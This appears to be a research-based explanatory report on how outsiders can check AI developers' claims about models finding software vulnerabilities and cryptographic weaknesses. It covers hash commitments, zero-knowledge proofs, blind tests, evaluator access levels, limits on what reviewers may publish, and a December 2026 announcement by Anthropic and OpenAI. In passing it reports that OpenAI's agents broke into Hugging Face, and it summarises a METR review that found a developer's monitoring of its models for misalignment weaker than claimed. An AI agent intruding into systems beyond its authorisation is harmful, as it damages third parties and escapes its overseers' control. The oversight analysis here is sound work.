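Hash commitments can also mislead if a developer hides its failures. Someone could commit to both "the market will rise" and "the market will fall", then reveal only the right prediction. Anthropic guards against this by never deleting a fingerprint from its list, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November, so outsiders can see how many commitments never led to a published flaw. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before publishing it, outsiders see only the fingerprint and the date, not why it was withdrawn.

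Finally, the developer has to keep its promise to publish. Anthropic said in April that it would replace each fingerprint with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the company's usual 90-day deadline without being revealed. The well-known FreeBSD flaw was also missing from the list, though it was on Anthropic's dashboard by November.

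### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. The friend then shows you the balls again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers your friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

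In 2023, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues presented a similar method for software flaws. Their tool, Cheesecloth, lets someone prove that they know an input that triggers a vulnerability in a program, without revealing that input. Roughly, the person runs the program on the secret input and records each step. Cheesecloth turns the program's rules into a very large set of equations that have a solution only if every step follows those rules and the run ends in a violation, such as writing outside the program's memory. The person then proves that they have a solution without showing it.

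The researchers tested this on known flaws in older software, including a memory error in FFmpeg and Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory.

Such a proof is stronger than a hash commitment because it shows immediately that the flaw is real. It still doesn't show who found the flaw or how much the search cost. It also normally identifies the program, so attackers know where to look. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the program, so it may not be practical for an exploit that chains several flaws in a modern browser.

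### Blind tests

A third party can keep the developer from choosing the examples by setting the test itself. It could take 100 programs, 20 of which each contain a flaw known only to the testers. The developer would run its scanner on all of them within a fixed budget and hand over every report. A scanner that flagged 15 of the flawed programs and four of the others would have found 75% of the flaws, with 15 of its 19 reports correct. The developer wouldn't have to give anyone the model, and nobody would have to publish an unpatched flaw.

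DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a large competition along these lines, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and the teams' AI systems had to find and fix them without human help. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 that were already in the software.

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A developer running the test on its own computers could also have its staff help, or use a stronger model than the one it claims to be testing. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym results for Mythos Preview have this second weakness, because Anthropic ran those trials itself.

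In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how well an auditor could detect a related trick, in which a developer passes off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Seeing inside the model was decisive, and helped more than asking more questions or using more computing power. This suggests that an auditor can't always make up for limited access by running more tests, though the researchers used 1,500 small, simple models and the result may not carry over to a large one.

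### Levels of access for evaluators

Evaluators with access to a model can test it far more thoroughly than the public can. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access. The last column of the table applies them to a vulnerability scanner.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it could establish about a scanner |
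|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Can put questions to the model and read its answers; basic information about the developer's own tests | That the model can do a task, if it succeeds |
| AL2 | Can also see some of the model's internal workings and train it on new data; test methods and sample sizes | More about whether a failure reflects a real limit; how representative the developer's scores are |
| AL3 | Can see and alter the model's internal workings fully; complete reports and transcripts of the developer's tests | The best estimate of hidden abilities; whether the published results match the records |

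Even the lowest level can include a version of the model without its usual refusals, which an evaluator would need to test a scanner. With safeguards on, GPT-5.5 completed no ExploitGym tasks when given the ordinary instructions, but this was very weak evidence about its ability.

An evaluator who sees a model write a working exploit doesn't need to look inside the model to know it can write one. Deeper access matters more when the model fails, because the evaluator may have given it poor instructions or too little time. So the lowest level of access is often enough to confirm that a scanner is powerful, but not that it is safe.

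Someone who suspects exaggeration may find the transcripts at the highest level more useful than the view inside the model. The transcripts would show how many attempts failed, how much people helped, and whether the developer published only its best runs.

Evaluators also need time. The EU's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they have little time to design new ones or repeat those that go wrong. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluators may end up describing a version that nobody uses.

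### Who decides what reviewers may publish?

A reviewer with excellent access is of little use to the public if the developer controls what the reviewer can say. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could look into only seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

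Developers have some good reasons to want this control. A report could reveal trade secrets, help attackers or expose the company to lawsuits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should be able to remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Reviewers would have the final say over the rest of the report and would state whether anything removed was important to their conclusions.

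METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already publishes statements of this kind. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the information removed from it was not important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers can't see what was removed, but they know whether METR considered it important to the conclusions.

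Letting a developer block publication of a review is worse than letting it remove passages, because readers may never learn that the review took place. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and blocked four of the five unfavourable ones, the public would see five good reviews and one bad one.

Anthropic had this power over a METR review but allowed its publication in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and the reviewers said they hadn't changed any conclusions during the company's checks.

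Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on the private examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

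The review is only one case, and it concerned a different kind of claim from those about vulnerability scanners. But it is a useful warning against thinking well of evidence because it is secret, as participants in the secrecy experiments tended to do. Readers who are sure the hidden evidence would be reassuring already have reason to feel reassured, and if they aren't sure, the evidence might turn out to be worrying.

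METR had much wider access when it reviewed another part of the same report in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they named no algorithms and withheld the methods. This makes their claim harder for outsiders to judge than those about Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic described a few flaws in detail.

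It is also a change from July, when Anthropic publicly described mathematical flaws that Claude had found in cryptographic algorithms. One result was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another concerned AES, a widely used encryption standard. According to Cryptography Engineering (2026), the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify, because anyone with the code could run it against a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours and check that it recovered secret keys. The AES result was a subtle speed-up, which is much harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to make sure that it proves the right thing.

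The table applies the seven questions to the December announcement.

| Question | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | "Weaknesses" in the mathematics of some current cryptography; the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected |
| Version | Unreleased models, not named |
| Search and cost | Not stated; the companies are also withholding the exact timelines |
| Public tools at equal cost | No comparison |
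| Validity and severity | Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid; the severity is unclear |
| Who chose the examples | The two companies, in consultation with the US government about what to disclose |
| Targets chosen by others | The cryptography was already in wide use, but nobody outside set the test |

The claim doesn't specify how serious the weaknesses are. A "weakness" could let someone read encrypted messages in an afternoon, or it could make an impractical attack slightly easier but still impractical. The companies also said that their *researchers* found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which suggests that the models did important work, but not necessarily that they did it alone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) goes a little further than the companies' statement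 by crediting the models with the discovery in its headline.

The best evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency had no product to sell, and its experts could check a mathematical weakness. But the US had briefed it, and the public doesn't know how much the agency saw or whether it tested the result itself. Its confirmation makes it very likely that the weaknesses are real, but doesn't show how much the models contributed or how many failed attempts came first.

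Officials seemed to disagree about how serious the discoveries were. According to The Rupture Brief, three US agencies jointly said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but some years away. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Bloomingbit, citing the Financial Times, reported that the findings didn't break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance, which rules out one of the worst possibilities.

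The companies' behaviour is some evidence that they take the problem seriously. Both had planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Doing this quickly is expensive and would be strange to do for publicity alone.

Selection is also less of a worry with cryptographic algorithms than with software flaws, because only a few algorithms protect most internet traffic, and cryptographers have been attacking them for decades. A serious weakness in any of them would be remarkable no matter how many the companies had tried, but a very slight one would be much less remarkable. Outsiders can't tell whether the weakness is serious or slight.

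The companies could have offered more evidence without revealing the attack. A hash commitment to the full write-up would have fixed its contents while keeping them secret, but the statement doesn't include one. If the attack is fast enough to run, an outsider could also generate new keys and ask the companies to break them. This would be very convincing, but it would reveal which algorithm is affected.

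The missing details matter more for some decisions than for others. A bank deciding whether to replace its encryption has enough information, because the NSA's advice to hurry is just as good if people did most of the work. An investor trying to judge how capable the unreleased models are has learned much less. The weaknesses are probably real, but nothing public shows how serious they are, what they cost to find, or whether a model that anyone can use would have found them too.
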